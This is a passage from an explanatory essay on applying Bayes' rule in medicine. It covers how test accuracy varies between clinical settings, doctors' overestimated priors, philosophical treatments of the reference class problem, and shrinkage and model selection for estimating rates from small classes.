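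*Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires* describes a real example of this check. The questionnaires were for somatic symptom disorder, in which distress about bodily symptoms disrupts a person's life, and their published accuracy figures came from settings where the disorder was common. The researchers gave them to unselected patients in general practice. One recommended pair of cut-offs marked 9% of these patients as positive, which was incompatible with the published accuracy figures for that pair. Another pair marked 23% as positive, which was only partly compatible with its published figures.

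### How much a test's accuracy varies

Many textbook examples treat a test's error rates as fixed properties of the test. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces this assumption to Ledley and Lusted, who held that sensitivity and specificity depend on the disease and not on the population. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, so the town's 5% false positive rate is a specificity of 95%. Sensitivity is usually defined as the share of people with the disease who test positive, which encourages the assumption because it doesn't name a population.

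The spectrum effect is the variation in a test's accuracy between groups of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues credit its first description to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned in 1978 that studies with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent how a test performs in practice. To show how large the effect can be, Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a disease defined by a cut-off on a continuous trait that the test measures with some error. As they made the disease more common, sensitivity rose and specificity fell, each by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

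Real data are less consistent than the simulation. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results), about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between how common the disease was and the test's accuracy. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. A more recent analysis of over 550 meta-analyses found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity, as the simulation predicts.

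*Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 156 studies of 13 tests, comparing patients not yet referred to a specialist with patients already referred. The tests included symptoms, rapid tests for flu and strep throat, a stool test, a dementia questionnaire and an ultrasound scan. From the simulation, we would expect lower sensitivity and higher specificity before referral, but none of the 13 tests showed that pattern. Seven had higher sensitivity and lower specificity before referral, two had higher values for both, and four had lower values for both.

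Some differences were large. Before referral, a flu test was 21 percentage points more sensitive and ultrasound for sinusitis was 22 points less sensitive. A possible reason symptoms were more sensitive before referral is that family doctors, afraid of missing a cancer, call borderline signs positive more readily, which also produces more false positives. Some comparisons rest on only a few studies, and for six of the seven symptoms the uncertainty ranges in the two settings overlapped. So the direction of the difference for any one test is less certain than the general finding that accuracy varies between settings.

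Results differ on whether faecal calprotectin, a stool test for bowel disease, is more sensitive before or after referral. In the 2025 study it was 7 to 11 percentage points less sensitive before referral, depending on the cut-off. *Explaining differences in diagnostic test accuracy between primary and secondary care* (Vijfschagt, de Boer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference abstract from an overlapping group, pooled individual patient records and reported the opposite in its preliminary results. Sensitivity was 89% in primary care and 76% in specialist care, with specificities of 84% and 93%.

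These figures show how much borrowing can change the result. In the abstract, 11% of the primary care patients had bowel disease, compared with 41% of the specialists' patients. If a family doctor's patient tests positive, the primary care figures give a 41% chance of disease. Combining the 11% prior with the specialists' sensitivity and specificity raises this to 57%, and using the specialists' 41% prior as well raises it to 88%.

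We can see more of the mechanism in data on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* (Geersing, Takada and colleagues, 2022) pooled the individual records of 35,248 patients with a suspected embolism from 23 studies. One strategy for ruling out an embolism combines the Wells rule, a score based on symptoms and risk factors, with D-dimer, a blood test for the remains of clots. The table shows its results, with the last two columns calculated from the reported figures.

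| Setting | Patients with an embolism | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a positive result | Probability of embolism after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 9% | 96% | 49% | 1.9 | 16% |
| Referred to a specialist | 20% | 98% | 37% | 1.6 | 28% |
| In hospital or a nursing home | 24% | 99% | 20% | 1.2 | 28% |

Sensitivity hardly changes, but specificity falls by more than half because the patients *without* an embolism differ between these settings. In primary care, their median D-dimer level was 440 ng/ml, and 9% had recently had surgery or been immobile. In hospitals and nursing homes, the median was 1,000 ng/ml, and 35% had recently had surgery or been immobile. A hospital doctor who used the primary care accuracy figures would put the probability of embolism after a positive result at 38% instead of 28%.

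A test's accuracy can also vary without affecting the posterior much, because Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two likelihoods. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve the term "spectrum bias" for cases in which the likelihood ratio changes too. In their study of 1,781 women who had cervical smear tests, age, study setting and human papillomavirus test result all affected sensitivity or specificity, but not all of them changed the likelihood ratios.

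### The people who get tested

The pre-test probability is the probability, just before the test, that a particular patient has the disease. It equals the town's prevalence for a random resident, but not for the clinic's patients. In the 2025 study by Vijfschagt and colleagues, the median share of patients with the disease was 19% before referral and 32% after it. Even the 19% isn't the prevalence in the population, because these patients had already gone to a doctor with symptoms.

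Prevalence among the people tested can matter more than a test's accuracy. PERC, another rule for pulmonary embolism, uses eight clinical items to identify patients who need no further testing. Geersing and colleagues evaluated it in patients with a low or moderate Wells score. Among the patients PERC cleared, 1.1% of those in emergency departments that people visit without a referral had an embolism, compared with 6.0% of those referred to a specialist. The likelihood ratio of a negative result was about 0.2 in both settings. Most of the difference came from the prior, since 7% of all the emergency patients had an embolism, compared with 20% of all the referred patients.

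A referral is evidence, like the symptom in the town. If a family doctor refers patients because an embolism seems likely, the 20% prior for referred patients already reflects that judgement, so using the judgement again would count it twice. One item in the Wells rule is whether the doctor thinks other diagnoses are less likely than an embolism. In Geersing and colleagues' primary care data, doctors thought so for 63% of patients with an embolism and 29% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Among referred patients the figures were 62% and 46%, a ratio of 1.3, probably because family doctors had already used this judgement to choose whom to refer.

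If we combine the 20% prior for referred patients with the primary care likelihood ratio of 2.2, we get a 36% probability of embolism. In the records, 1,902 of the 7,689 referred patients with this item had an embolism, or 25%. But referral doesn't weaken every sign. Signs of a clot in the leg had a likelihood ratio of about 4 in both groups, so we have to identify case by case which evidence overlaps with the referral.

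Doctors often have to estimate the pre-test probability without data like these. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave written cases to 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care, about half of them doctors still in training. The respondents estimated the probability of disease before and after a test, and an expert panel derived the correct ranges from published research.

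| Case | Median estimate before the test | Range from research |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% |

The median estimate was too high in every case. Morgan and colleagues also divided each person's odds after the test by their odds before it to get the likelihood ratio the person had in effect used. For a positive urine culture, the median ratio was 9.0, exactly the figure from research. But the respondents started from 20% instead of at most 1%, and their median estimate after the positive culture was 80%, when the right answer was at most 8.3%. Most said they would prescribe antibiotics. For a positive exercise test of the heart, they started too high and also used a likelihood ratio of 21, when the research gives 2.0 to 2.7.

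A survey of 414 family doctors in Istanbul, *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, also found overestimates in all six cases. The largest was for cervical cancer before any test. Written cases may exaggerate the problem, since many doctors aren't used to putting numbers on a diagnosis and may act more sensibly than their percentages suggest. Even so, these surveys are a good reason to check a doctor's estimate against the records of similar patients before using it as a prior.

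### A checklist

1. Write down everything the prior already takes into account, including the reason someone ordered the test. Don't multiply by the likelihood ratio of anything on that list.
2. Make sure that every term in the formula has the same conditions. If the prior is for people with a symptom, the likelihoods should be for people with that symptom too.
3. Calculate the posterior for every hypothesis and check that the results add up to 1.
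4. Ask whether anything apart from the disease could link the old evidence to the new, such as another illness that causes both.
5. Find out which patients the test's error rates came from and what share of them had the disease. If that share is very different from your prior, look for a study of patients more like yours.
6. Work out what share of tests should be positive, and compare it with the share that actually are.

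## Choosing among reference classes that disagree

A doctor looking for records of similar patients soon finds that one patient resembles several groups with different rates. Venn described this problem using an imaginary man called John Smith.

If 8 in 10 men aged fifty live another eleven years, we can easily infer something about Smith, who is fifty. But in practice we start with Smith and have to choose which class's statistics to use. He is a man, a vertebrate and an animal, and he may also have tuberculosis or come from a cold climate. Venn thought that logic gives no reason to prefer one of these classes, so we have to choose on practical grounds.

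In one version, Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty survive another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. All three figures can be true, although they suggest very different probabilities that Smith will survive the year. This conflict doesn't arise in ordinary logic, where a general statement such as "no man with this cancer lives five years" either implies an answer about Smith or leaves the question open, and true statements never contradict each other.

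The problem is mild when each class contains the next, as with animals, men and Englishmen. Venn preferred the narrower class because its members have more in common with Smith, but very narrow classes have too few members to give a stable rate. He therefore dropped one attribute after another until the class had enough cases. Insurers similarly charged consumptives more and sorted trades into ordinary, hazardous and extra-hazardous instead of setting a rate for each trade.

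The severe form arises when the classes overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose nine out of ten Englishmen who stay in Madeira are worse for it, while nine out of ten consumptives who stay there are better for it. Smith is a consumptive Englishman, and nobody has recorded how consumptive Englishmen fare there, so it is unclear whether he should go.

The two known rates alone put no limit on the missing one. For example, there could be 1,000 English visitors, of whom 100 improved, and 1,000 consumptive visitors, of whom 900 improved, with 50 people in both groups. All 50 could be among the 100 English visitors who improved. It is also possible that none of the 50 improved, since 900 English visitors and 100 consumptive visitors did not. The rate for people like Smith could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

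### Reichenbach's narrowest class

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach asked whether a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis should be assigned the death rate of forty-year-old men or that of people with tuberculosis. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes his answer: "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics." If there are figures for forty-year-old men with tuberculosis, we should use those.

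Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, separates this advice into two principles. Direct inference means inferring a probability for one member of a class from a frequency in that class. Under the first principle, if 5% of dogs have fleas, we have a reason to think that Flint, a neighbour's dog, has a 5% chance of having them. Under the second, we lose that reason if we know a different rate for a smaller class that Flint also belongs to, such as dachshunds.

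Reichenbach's rule works well when the classes are nested and the narrower one has plenty of cases. Hájek raises two objections. First, "reliable" is vague. Reliability comes in degrees and Reichenbach gives no cut-off, so two doctors with the same records could choose different classes because one demands 50 cases and the other 500. Second, we can't always rank classes by narrowness. For example, neither the class of Englishmen nor the class of consumptives contains the other.

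The narrowest class contains only John Smith. Its rate of improvement is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which until he has been to Madeira. The word "reliable" has to exclude this class, or the rule would never give a useful probability.

Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion and collecting more data when classes overlap and nobody has figures for the overlap. That is reasonable for a researcher, but it doesn't help Smith if he has to decide this winter.

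### Salmon's broadest homogeneous class

The philosopher Wesley Salmon recommended using the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous for an outcome if no further fact about its members divides it into groups with different rates. The earlier town's residents are not homogeneous for the disease, because 10% of those with a persistent cough have it, compared with 1% overall. A doctor whose patient has a persistent cough should therefore use the residents with that symptom as the reference class. If those born on a Tuesday have the same 10% rate, she shouldn't narrow the class by day of birth, because she would lose six-sevenths of her cases and gain nothing.

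Unlike Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class, Salmon's rule explains why some facts matter and others don't. Thorn points out that the two rules mostly agree in practice, because a known subset with a different rate shows that the larger class isn't homogeneous.

It is hard to know whether a class is homogeneous. If the details of Smith's lungs and the island's air determine what will happen to him, then the only truly homogeneous classes are those in which everyone improves or nobody does. If only the differences that people have discovered count, then whether a class is homogeneous depends on what they have measured. Thorn adds that Salmon defined reference classes as infinite sequences of events ordered in time, which is awkward for a population such as the dogs in a city.

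In the Madeira case, the rule shows that we're missing information. The rate for consumptive Englishmen can't be both 10% and 90%, so at least one of the two classes isn't homogeneous, but we can't tell which.

The philosopher James Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, objects that Salmon's test doesn't separate facts that help predict an event from facts that explain it. People with yellow fingers have a high rate of lung cancer, but yellow fingers don't cause it. Salmon also wanted a theory of explanation, and the objection is serious for that aim, but someone who only needs a prior can still use yellow fingers to estimate the probability of lung cancer.

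### Kyburg's intervals

Henry Kyburg, who worked on this problem from 1961, replaced single rates with intervals. A doctor who has seen few cases might know only that a rate is between 10% and 60%. The interval for a class with one member is 0% to 100%, which is correct but gives no information.

Two intervals agree, in Kyburg's system, when one lies inside the other. They disagree when they are separate or only partly overlap. The procedure, which Loui (1986), in *Computing Reference Classes*, turned into a computer program, is roughly as follows:

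1. List every class that the case belongs to, with the tightest known interval for each.
2. Take the class with the tightest interval.
3. Find all the classes whose intervals disagree with it. If it is narrower than every one of them, use its interval.
4. Otherwise, try the class with the next tightest interval.

Loui's example is the chance that the New York Mets, a baseball team, will win their next game. Suppose they win between 30% and 50% of their home games, and we know nothing about their home record when a particular pair of players plays. The interval for that narrower class is 0% to 100%, which contains the home interval, so we use 30% to 50%. If the narrower class had an interval of 10% to 60% and home games had 40% to 80%, the intervals would disagree and we would use the narrower class.

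Kyburg thereby gives "reliable" a more exact meaning, because a badly measured class no longer overrides a well-measured one just by being smaller. But his rule can discard relevant information. Suppose 25% of Californians have a university degree, and all we know about southern Californians is that their rate is between 5% and 25%. Because 25% falls within that range, Kyburg's rule treats the two as consistent and gives 25% for a southern Californian. Yet 25% is the highest rate the narrower evidence allows, and the true rate is probably lower. Thorn objects more generally that Kyburg and later writers allow some inferences that the narrower evidence should defeat.

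Kyburg's basic rule gives no useful answer for overlapping classes. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. If 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease, Kyburg's system puts Fred's chance of heart disease between 0% and 100%. In later work with Choh Man Teng, Kyburg proposed the smallest interval that covers both rates, which is 9% to 15% for Fred and 10% to 90% for Smith. But Fred has both risk factors, so his risk could well be above 15%.

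### Artificial classes joined by "or"

A preference for narrow classes creates another problem, because anyone can invent a narrow class. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, Eric has jaundice, and 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. Eric also belongs to the class of "jaundiced patients without hepatitis, or Eric". This class is smaller than the class of patients with jaundice, and we know its rate of hepatitis is close to 0%, because only Eric could have the disease. Reichenbach's rule would therefore reduce Eric's probability of hepatitis from 80% to nearly zero.

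The same trick works for any person and any outcome. If we define the class as "jaundiced patients with hepatitis, or Eric", his probability of having hepatitis is nearly 100%.

Kyburg and the philosopher John Pollock responded by restricting which classes may count, which excluded classes joined by "or". Kyburg noticed that his restrictions still allowed some artificial classes. They also exclude useful ones. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder that they describe as appearing in two populations, Jews of eastern European descent and French Canadians from a certain area. If all we know is that 2% of babies in the two populations combined have it, 2% is the sensible figure for a baby from either one.

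Eric's class is therefore misleading because we used the absence of hepatitis to choose its other members, not because its definition contains the word "or". People who notice this reject the class immediately, but a general rule for rejecting such classes is difficult to state. According to Thorn, theories since Reichenbach's have mostly relied on an unexplained idea that some properties are "projectable", meaning suitable for generalising from known cases to new ones.

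### An answer for Smith

Thorn argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that we can draw a conclusion about Smith without figures for consumptive Englishmen. The argument uses pairs of people instead of individuals.

We can pair each English visitor with each consumptive visitor and keep only the pairs in which both improved or neither did. With 1,000 people in each class, there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs in which both improved and 900 × 100 = 90,000 in which neither did, so both improved in half of the pairs we keep. The pair of Smith with himself is in this class, because he is both English and consumptive and has only one outcome. Thorn counts this class as narrower than either original class, and infers that Smith has a 50% chance of improving.

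In general, if the rates in the two classes are v and w, the formula is:

vw / [vw + (1 − v)(1 − w)]

Thorn reports a referee's objection that we could also form triples of one Englishman and two consumptives, all with the same outcome. This class is narrower still and gives Smith a 90% chance, while triples of two Englishmen and one consumptive would give 10%. Thorn replies by requiring the second and third person to be the same consumptive, which makes the class even narrower and brings back the 50%. Someone can then propose groups of four, so Thorn limits the size of the groups. Thorn admits to having no direct argument for this limit, but argues that every direct inference needs such a limit. Even with a single class in which 60% improve, pairs with matching outcomes would raise the figure to 69%.

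A bigger problem is that the formula counts the wider population's base rate twice, the same mistake as in the earlier example of the symptom and the positive test. It is right only if that base rate is 50%.

The error is obvious in Fred's case, where Thorn's formula combines rates of 15% and 9% into a 1.7% chance of heart disease, far below the rate for people with either risk factor alone.

Pollock's approach avoids this error. In his earlier work he largely followed Reichenbach, but based inferences on "nomic probabilities", which cover cases that the laws of nature allow as well as those that actually occur. If two overlapping classes disagreed, he drew no conclusion. By 2011 he had found a way to estimate the missing rate. He considered all possible sets with the known sizes and rates, and showed that in nearly all of them the overlap has a rate close to

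vw(1 − u) / [vw + u(1 − v − w)]

where u is the rate among all objects. Although it looks different, this is the same as multiplying the two odds and dividing by the prior odds, the rule for conditionally independent evidence from the previous section.

| Case | Rates in the two classes | Wider rate (u) | Thorn | Pollock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, if few visitors to Madeira improve | 10% and 90% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
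| Smith, if most visitors improve | 10% and 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Fred, if 5% of people get heart disease | 15% and 9% | 5% | 1.7% | 25% |
| An example of Thorn's | 50% and 50% | 1% | 50% | 99% |

Thorn finds the last result peculiar. But if something affects 1% of people, belonging to a class in which half are affected is strong evidence of being affected, and belonging to two such classes is stronger evidence. Under conditional independence, 99% is the correct answer.

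Thorn's better objection is that Pollock's u is the rate among all objects. These include every stone and leaf, so the rate of gun ownership, for example, is practically zero, and the formula gives extreme results. A doctor would instead use the rate among visitors to Madeira, but then she is choosing a reference class again. Thorn also objects that Pollock is too confident. If u is 50%, Pollock's method makes it nearly certain that half of the consumptive Englishmen improve, although the real figure could be anything.

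Pollock's formula is therefore a better starting point than Thorn's where there is a sensible wider population, but its answer depends on conditional independence. For Smith, this means that Englishmen are as likely as anyone else to be consumptive, both among visitors who improve and among those who don't. If Englishmen suffer in Madeira because they drink too much there, and wine is especially bad for consumptives, the formula will overestimate Smith's chance of improving.

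### Random worlds

Fahiem Bacchus, Adam Grove, Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller developed a method that avoids choosing a reference class. They start with a fixed vocabulary, such as "has jaundice" and "has hepatitis", and list every way these terms could apply to a population of N individuals. They give each of these "worlds" the same probability, then delete the worlds that conflict with what they know. The probability of a claim is the share of the remaining worlds in which it is true, as N becomes very large.

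A small example shows how this produces ordinary direct inference. Suppose ten patients, including Eric, have jaundice, and we know that eight of them have hepatitis. There are 45 ways to choose which eight, and Eric is among the eight in 36 of them, so his probability of hepatitis is 36/45, or 80%. This matches the rate in his class without our having to assume that it should.

Several of the rules above also follow from counting worlds. If we learn that Eric is tall but have no statistics about height, his probability of hepatitis stays at 80%. If we learn that he has a fever, and that nearly all jaundiced patients with fever have hepatitis, it rises to nearly 100%. The artificial class of "jaundiced patients without hepatitis, or Eric" has a rate close to 0% in almost every world, so learning that rate eliminates almost no worlds and doesn't change Eric's probability. The Tay-Sachs figure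 does eliminate worlds, so the method uses it even though the class contains an "or".

The random-worlds method also uses statistics about classes the individual may or may not belong to. Suppose 90% of birds chirp but only 20% of moody magpies do, and Tweety is a magpie whose mood we don't know. Reference class theories typically ignore the moody magpies and give a 90% probability that Tweety chirps. Random worlds gives less than 90%, since Tweety might be moody.

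Bacchus and colleagues illustrate overlapping classes with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are often pacifists, and Republicans usually aren't. If hardly anyone else belongs to both groups, their method gives Thorn's formula. If 80% of each class has the property in question, for instance, the probability is about 94%. The method also gives Smith a 50% chance if consumptive Englishmen are rare in Madeira.

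Random worlds therefore has the same problem as Thorn's formula when we don't supply a wider rate. It treats all worlds as equally probable, and in most of them about half of the population has any given property, so it starts with a base rate of 50%.

The method also depends on vocabulary. If the only colour word is "white", an object has a 1/2 probability of being white. If we add "red" and "blue" and define every object that isn't white as one or the other, the probability falls to 1/3, although we have learned nothing about the object. Bacchus and colleagues discuss several responses, including accepting that the choice of words reflects a person's assumptions, but don't settle on one.

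A third limitation is that the method doesn't learn from samples, at least when we describe the sample in the obvious way. If 90% of the birds in a sample fly, the probability that a bird outside the sample flies is still 1/2, because the equal weighting treats the two groups as unrelated. A variant called random propensities does learn, but too readily. Given that all giraffes are tall, it implies that almost everything is tall.

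The method is still a useful advance on rules for picking one class because it can combine many kinds of information. But it replaces the difficult choice of a class with a difficult choice of vocabulary and prior over worlds.

### Hájek's wider argument

Hájek argues that most accounts of probability have their own versions of the reference class problem, though people often treat it as an objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies.

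On the classical account, an event's probability is the share of equally possible cases in which it happens. Smith's probability of improving then depends on how we divide up the cases. It is 1/2 if the cases are "better" and "worse", and 1/3 if they are "better", "the same" and "worse".

On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. "Smith is English" and "Smith is consumptive" support different probabilities, so we must choose which evidence to use. The natural answer is to use all of it, though the probability still depends on the choice of language, as it does in the random-worlds method.

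Propensity theorists think of a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. For a die, the set-up is clearly a throw. Smith's set-up is less clear. It could be an Englishman going to Madeira or a consumptive going there, and these have different tendencies.

Subjectivists regard probabilities as degrees of belief. Some also think these degrees of belief should match known frequencies, so they need to say which frequency Smith's doctor should match.

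Some versions of subjectivism and the propensity theory appear to escape the reference class problem. A subjectivist can require only that a person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. A propensity theorist can say that the probability belongs to Smith's complete, unrepeatable situation. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why probability should guide what we do. On the first view, any consistent number is acceptable, so it is unclear why Smith should act on his doctor's 70%. On the second, the probability is a tendency of one unrepeatable situation, so nobody can find out what it is.

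Some attempts to rescue frequentism privilege one universal set. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, proposes that all probabilities ultimately come from phase space, the set of all possible positions and momenta of the particles in a physical system. This could explain why coins and gases have the probabilities they do, but Smith's doctor has no way of calculating from particles what happens to people with consumption. Hubert accepts that some ordinary talk about probability needs a different account.

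Hájek's solution divides the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is what Smith's probability of improving really is. Textbooks usually treat unconditional probability as basic and define P(A|B) as P(A and B)/P(B), but Hájek takes conditional probability as basic. Smith's probability of improving is then 10% given that he is an English visitor and 90% given that he is a consumptive visitor, with no further "real" probability to find. The two figures are compatible, just as he can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player.

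The epistemological problem is which of these conditional probabilities he should use when he decides whether to go, and Hájek concedes that it remains. Jaynes's notation, in which every probability is conditional on background information X, has the same limit. It makes us write down our assumptions, but it doesn't supply a number for a combination of facts when nobody has counted the cases that share it.

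### The subjective Bayesian reply

A subjective Bayesian can reply that Smith's doctor doesn't need to choose a class. She should condition on everything she knows about him and use the two statistics as evidence about the missing rate.

Suppose she considers three possibilities. Perhaps his illness matters most, and about 90% of consumptive Englishmen improve, like other consumptives. Perhaps whatever harms Englishmen matters most, and the rate is about 10%. Or the two effects might balance, at about 50%. If she gives these probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, her probability that Smith will improve is

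0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 62%.

A colleague who gives them 30%, 60% and 10% gets 38%. The doctors disagree, but they can now say why, and evidence can bring their estimates closer. If ten consumptive Englishmen go to Madeira and eight of them improve, Bayes' rule raises the first doctor's probability for the next one to 89% and her colleague's to 87%. Neither has to decide when the new class becomes "reliable", because their probabilities change gradually as cases come in.

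This also partly answers Hájek's charge. On this view, degrees of belief guide action because they are the numbers people act on. Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. People who start with different degrees of belief often come to agree after seeing the same evidence, provided none of them ruled out the truth beforehand.

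The doctors still have to choose a reference class. The Bayesian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that learning from frequencies depends on judging the cases exchangeable, meaning that only the number of successes matters, not which cases succeeded. Both doctors treated Smith and the ten visitors as exchangeable. This may be a mistake if the ten were young and rich and Smith is fifty and poor. To decide whether it is, the doctors have to decide which facts about Smith matter.

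In the philosophy of medicine, Jonathan Fuller argued that doctors should interpret probabilities as credences (degrees of belief) about individual patients, partly to avoid the reference class problem. Devanesan (2023) replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that this misidentifies the difficulty, because however we interpret a probability, we still have to decide which objective considerations should determine it.

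Devanesan's point seems right for a single patient, especially before the ten visitors have gone. At that stage nothing in the records favours 62% over 38%, and Smith has to judge which doctor understands his illness better. An institution that makes predictions about thousands of people is in a better position, because it can check its predictions against what happens. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that purely statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for large numbers of predictions but can't solve it for one individual.

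## Estimating a rate from small classes or rival models

A doctor may know which class a patient belongs to but not the disease rate in that class, because the class is small. Suppose a man who once worked at a tannery moves to the town in the earlier examples, and his new doctor wants a prior for the disease. Of the town's 20,000 residents, 200 (1%) have it. Twenty residents used to work at the same tannery, and 2 of them (10%) have it.

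The former tannery workers resemble this man much more than the other residents do, so their rate is more relevant to him, but it is much less precise. One more case among them would raise the rate to 15%, and one fewer would lower it to 5%. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of how far chance could have moved a figure, runs from about 1% to 32% for the tannery workers and from 0.9% to 1.1% for the town.

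Reichenbach would use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which leaves the doctor to decide whether 20 people are enough. She can avoid this all-or-nothing choice by using both figures. If she gives the town's rate the weight of 100 cases, it is as if she had already seen 100 people like her patient and found 1 of them ill. Adding the 20 tannery workers gives

(1 + 2) / (100 + 20) = 3/120 = 2.5%.

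Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate from a small class towards the rate in a larger one. As the small class grows, the estimate moves closer to that class's own rate. With the same weight of 100, 20 cases among 200 tannery workers would give an estimate of 7%, and 200 among 2,000 would give 9.6%.

If the man tests positive on the town's test, which has a likelihood ratio of 18, his probability of disease is 15% using the town's rate as the prior, 32% using the compromise and 67% using the tannery's rate. The compromise of 2.5% isn't a base rate, because 100 of the 120 people used to calculate it are imaginary. They serve the same purpose as the 12 imaginary patients who represented a doctor's opinion in Llewelyn's account of priors.

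### Where the weight comes from

The answer depends mostly on the weight of 100. A weight of 10 would give 7%, and a weight of 1,000 would give 1.2%.

The doctor can estimate the weight from other classes. If the disease is about equally common in every trade in the town, 2 cases in 20 are probably bad luck and the town's rate should get a large weight. If the rate varies widely between trades, the tannery may well be different too, and the weight should be small. Under the usual model for rates that vary between classes (a beta distribution), the weight is

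m(1 − m) / V − 1

where m is the average rate and V is the variance of the true rates, the square of their standard deviation. With an average of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, this is 0.0099/0.0001 − 1, or 98, which is close to the 100 above. With a standard deviation of 3 points the weight is only 10.

Nobody observes the true rates. Observed rates in classes of 20 vary by chance, and would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points even if every trade had a true rate of exactly 1%. The doctor therefore has to subtract the variance that chance would produce from the observed variance. An observed standard deviation of 2.4 points implies a true one of about 1 point, which gives the tannery's figures some influence, whereas 2.2 points would give them none. Measuring the spread precisely enough to distinguish the two takes records on a great many trades.

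Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes, because the prior comes from the same body of data as the case. Efron's *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* traces some of its ideas to work by Robbins in the 1950s. A hierarchical model also treats the weight itself as uncertain. If the records on all the trades leave weights of 10 and 100 equally probable, the estimate for the tannery is the average of 7% and 2.5%, or about 4.8%. Andrew Gelman regards empirical Bayes as now "folded into" hierarchical models, which he prefers because they belong to a coherent theory that also covers checking the model.

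### Which other classes to learn from

A well-known example of shrinkage comes from baseball. Early in the 1970 season, Roberto Clemente had 18 hits in 45 attempts, an average of 0.400. Shrinking this towards the average of a group of 18 players gave 0.294. Clemente hit 0.346 over the rest of the season, so this estimate was too low, but over all 18 players shrinkage cut the total squared error by more than two-thirds.

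Few people mind when shrinkage is unfair to one player but more accurate overall. Shrinkage would be harder to accept if the 18 players were experimental drugs for a fatal disease and 0.400 were the cure rate of the best one, because it might hide a real breakthrough. Efron treats this as a question of "relevance", meaning which other cases may be used to estimate this one.

The choice of comparison group can matter more than the weight. The doctor might compare the tannery with the town's other trades, as above, or with workplaces elsewhere that used the same chemicals. Suppose the disease rates in those workplaces average 8%, with a true standard deviation of 4 points. The formula then gives a weight of 45, and the estimate is (3.6 + 2)/65, or 8.6%. The tannery's own figures are the same in both calculations. She again has to choose a reference class, this time for the tannery instead of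 the man.

### Choosing a class as one chooses a model

In court, each side has a reason to prefer a different class. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, describes a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers want a low background risk, so they compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendants point out that she smokes. A jury would probably reject a class such as women who own blue handbags, like sushi and drive red cars, so both sides will offer plausible classes, and intuition doesn't help much in choosing between those.

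Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. Suppose we want to predict students' grades from the hours they study. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data, while a very wiggly curve passes close to every point but predicts new students' grades badly because it is overfitted, meaning that it has fitted the noise. A very narrow class is overfitted in the same way, and a very broad one leaves out useful information.

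Statisticians use several criteria to balance fit against complexity. According to a University of Kent blog post, the main one in Cheng's full essay is Akaike's information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L is the highest probability the model can give the data by adjusting those quantities. Lower scores are better. A better fit lowers the score and each extra quantity adds 2, so an extra rate is worth including only if it makes the data more than 2.7 times as probable.

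In the town, one model has a single rate for everyone, and a rival model has one rate for former tannery workers and another for everyone else. With 2 of the 20 workers ill, separate rates make the records about 18 times as probable, so AIC selects the narrow class and its 10%. If only 1 worker were ill, separate rates would make the records 2.3 times as probable, and AIC would select the town's 1%. A single diagnosis would change the man's prior from 1% to 10%. With shrinkage and a weight of 100, the same diagnosis would change it from 1.7% to 2.5%, which seems much more reasonable. Akaike derived the criterion for large samples, so it is only a rough guide with so few cases.

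AIC ranks only the classes that someone has proposed. Cheng accepts this limit because nobody knows how to find the single best model, and argues that a court only has to decide which side's class is better. That is a fair answer for a trial, but a doctor has no opposing side to suggest a class she overlooked.

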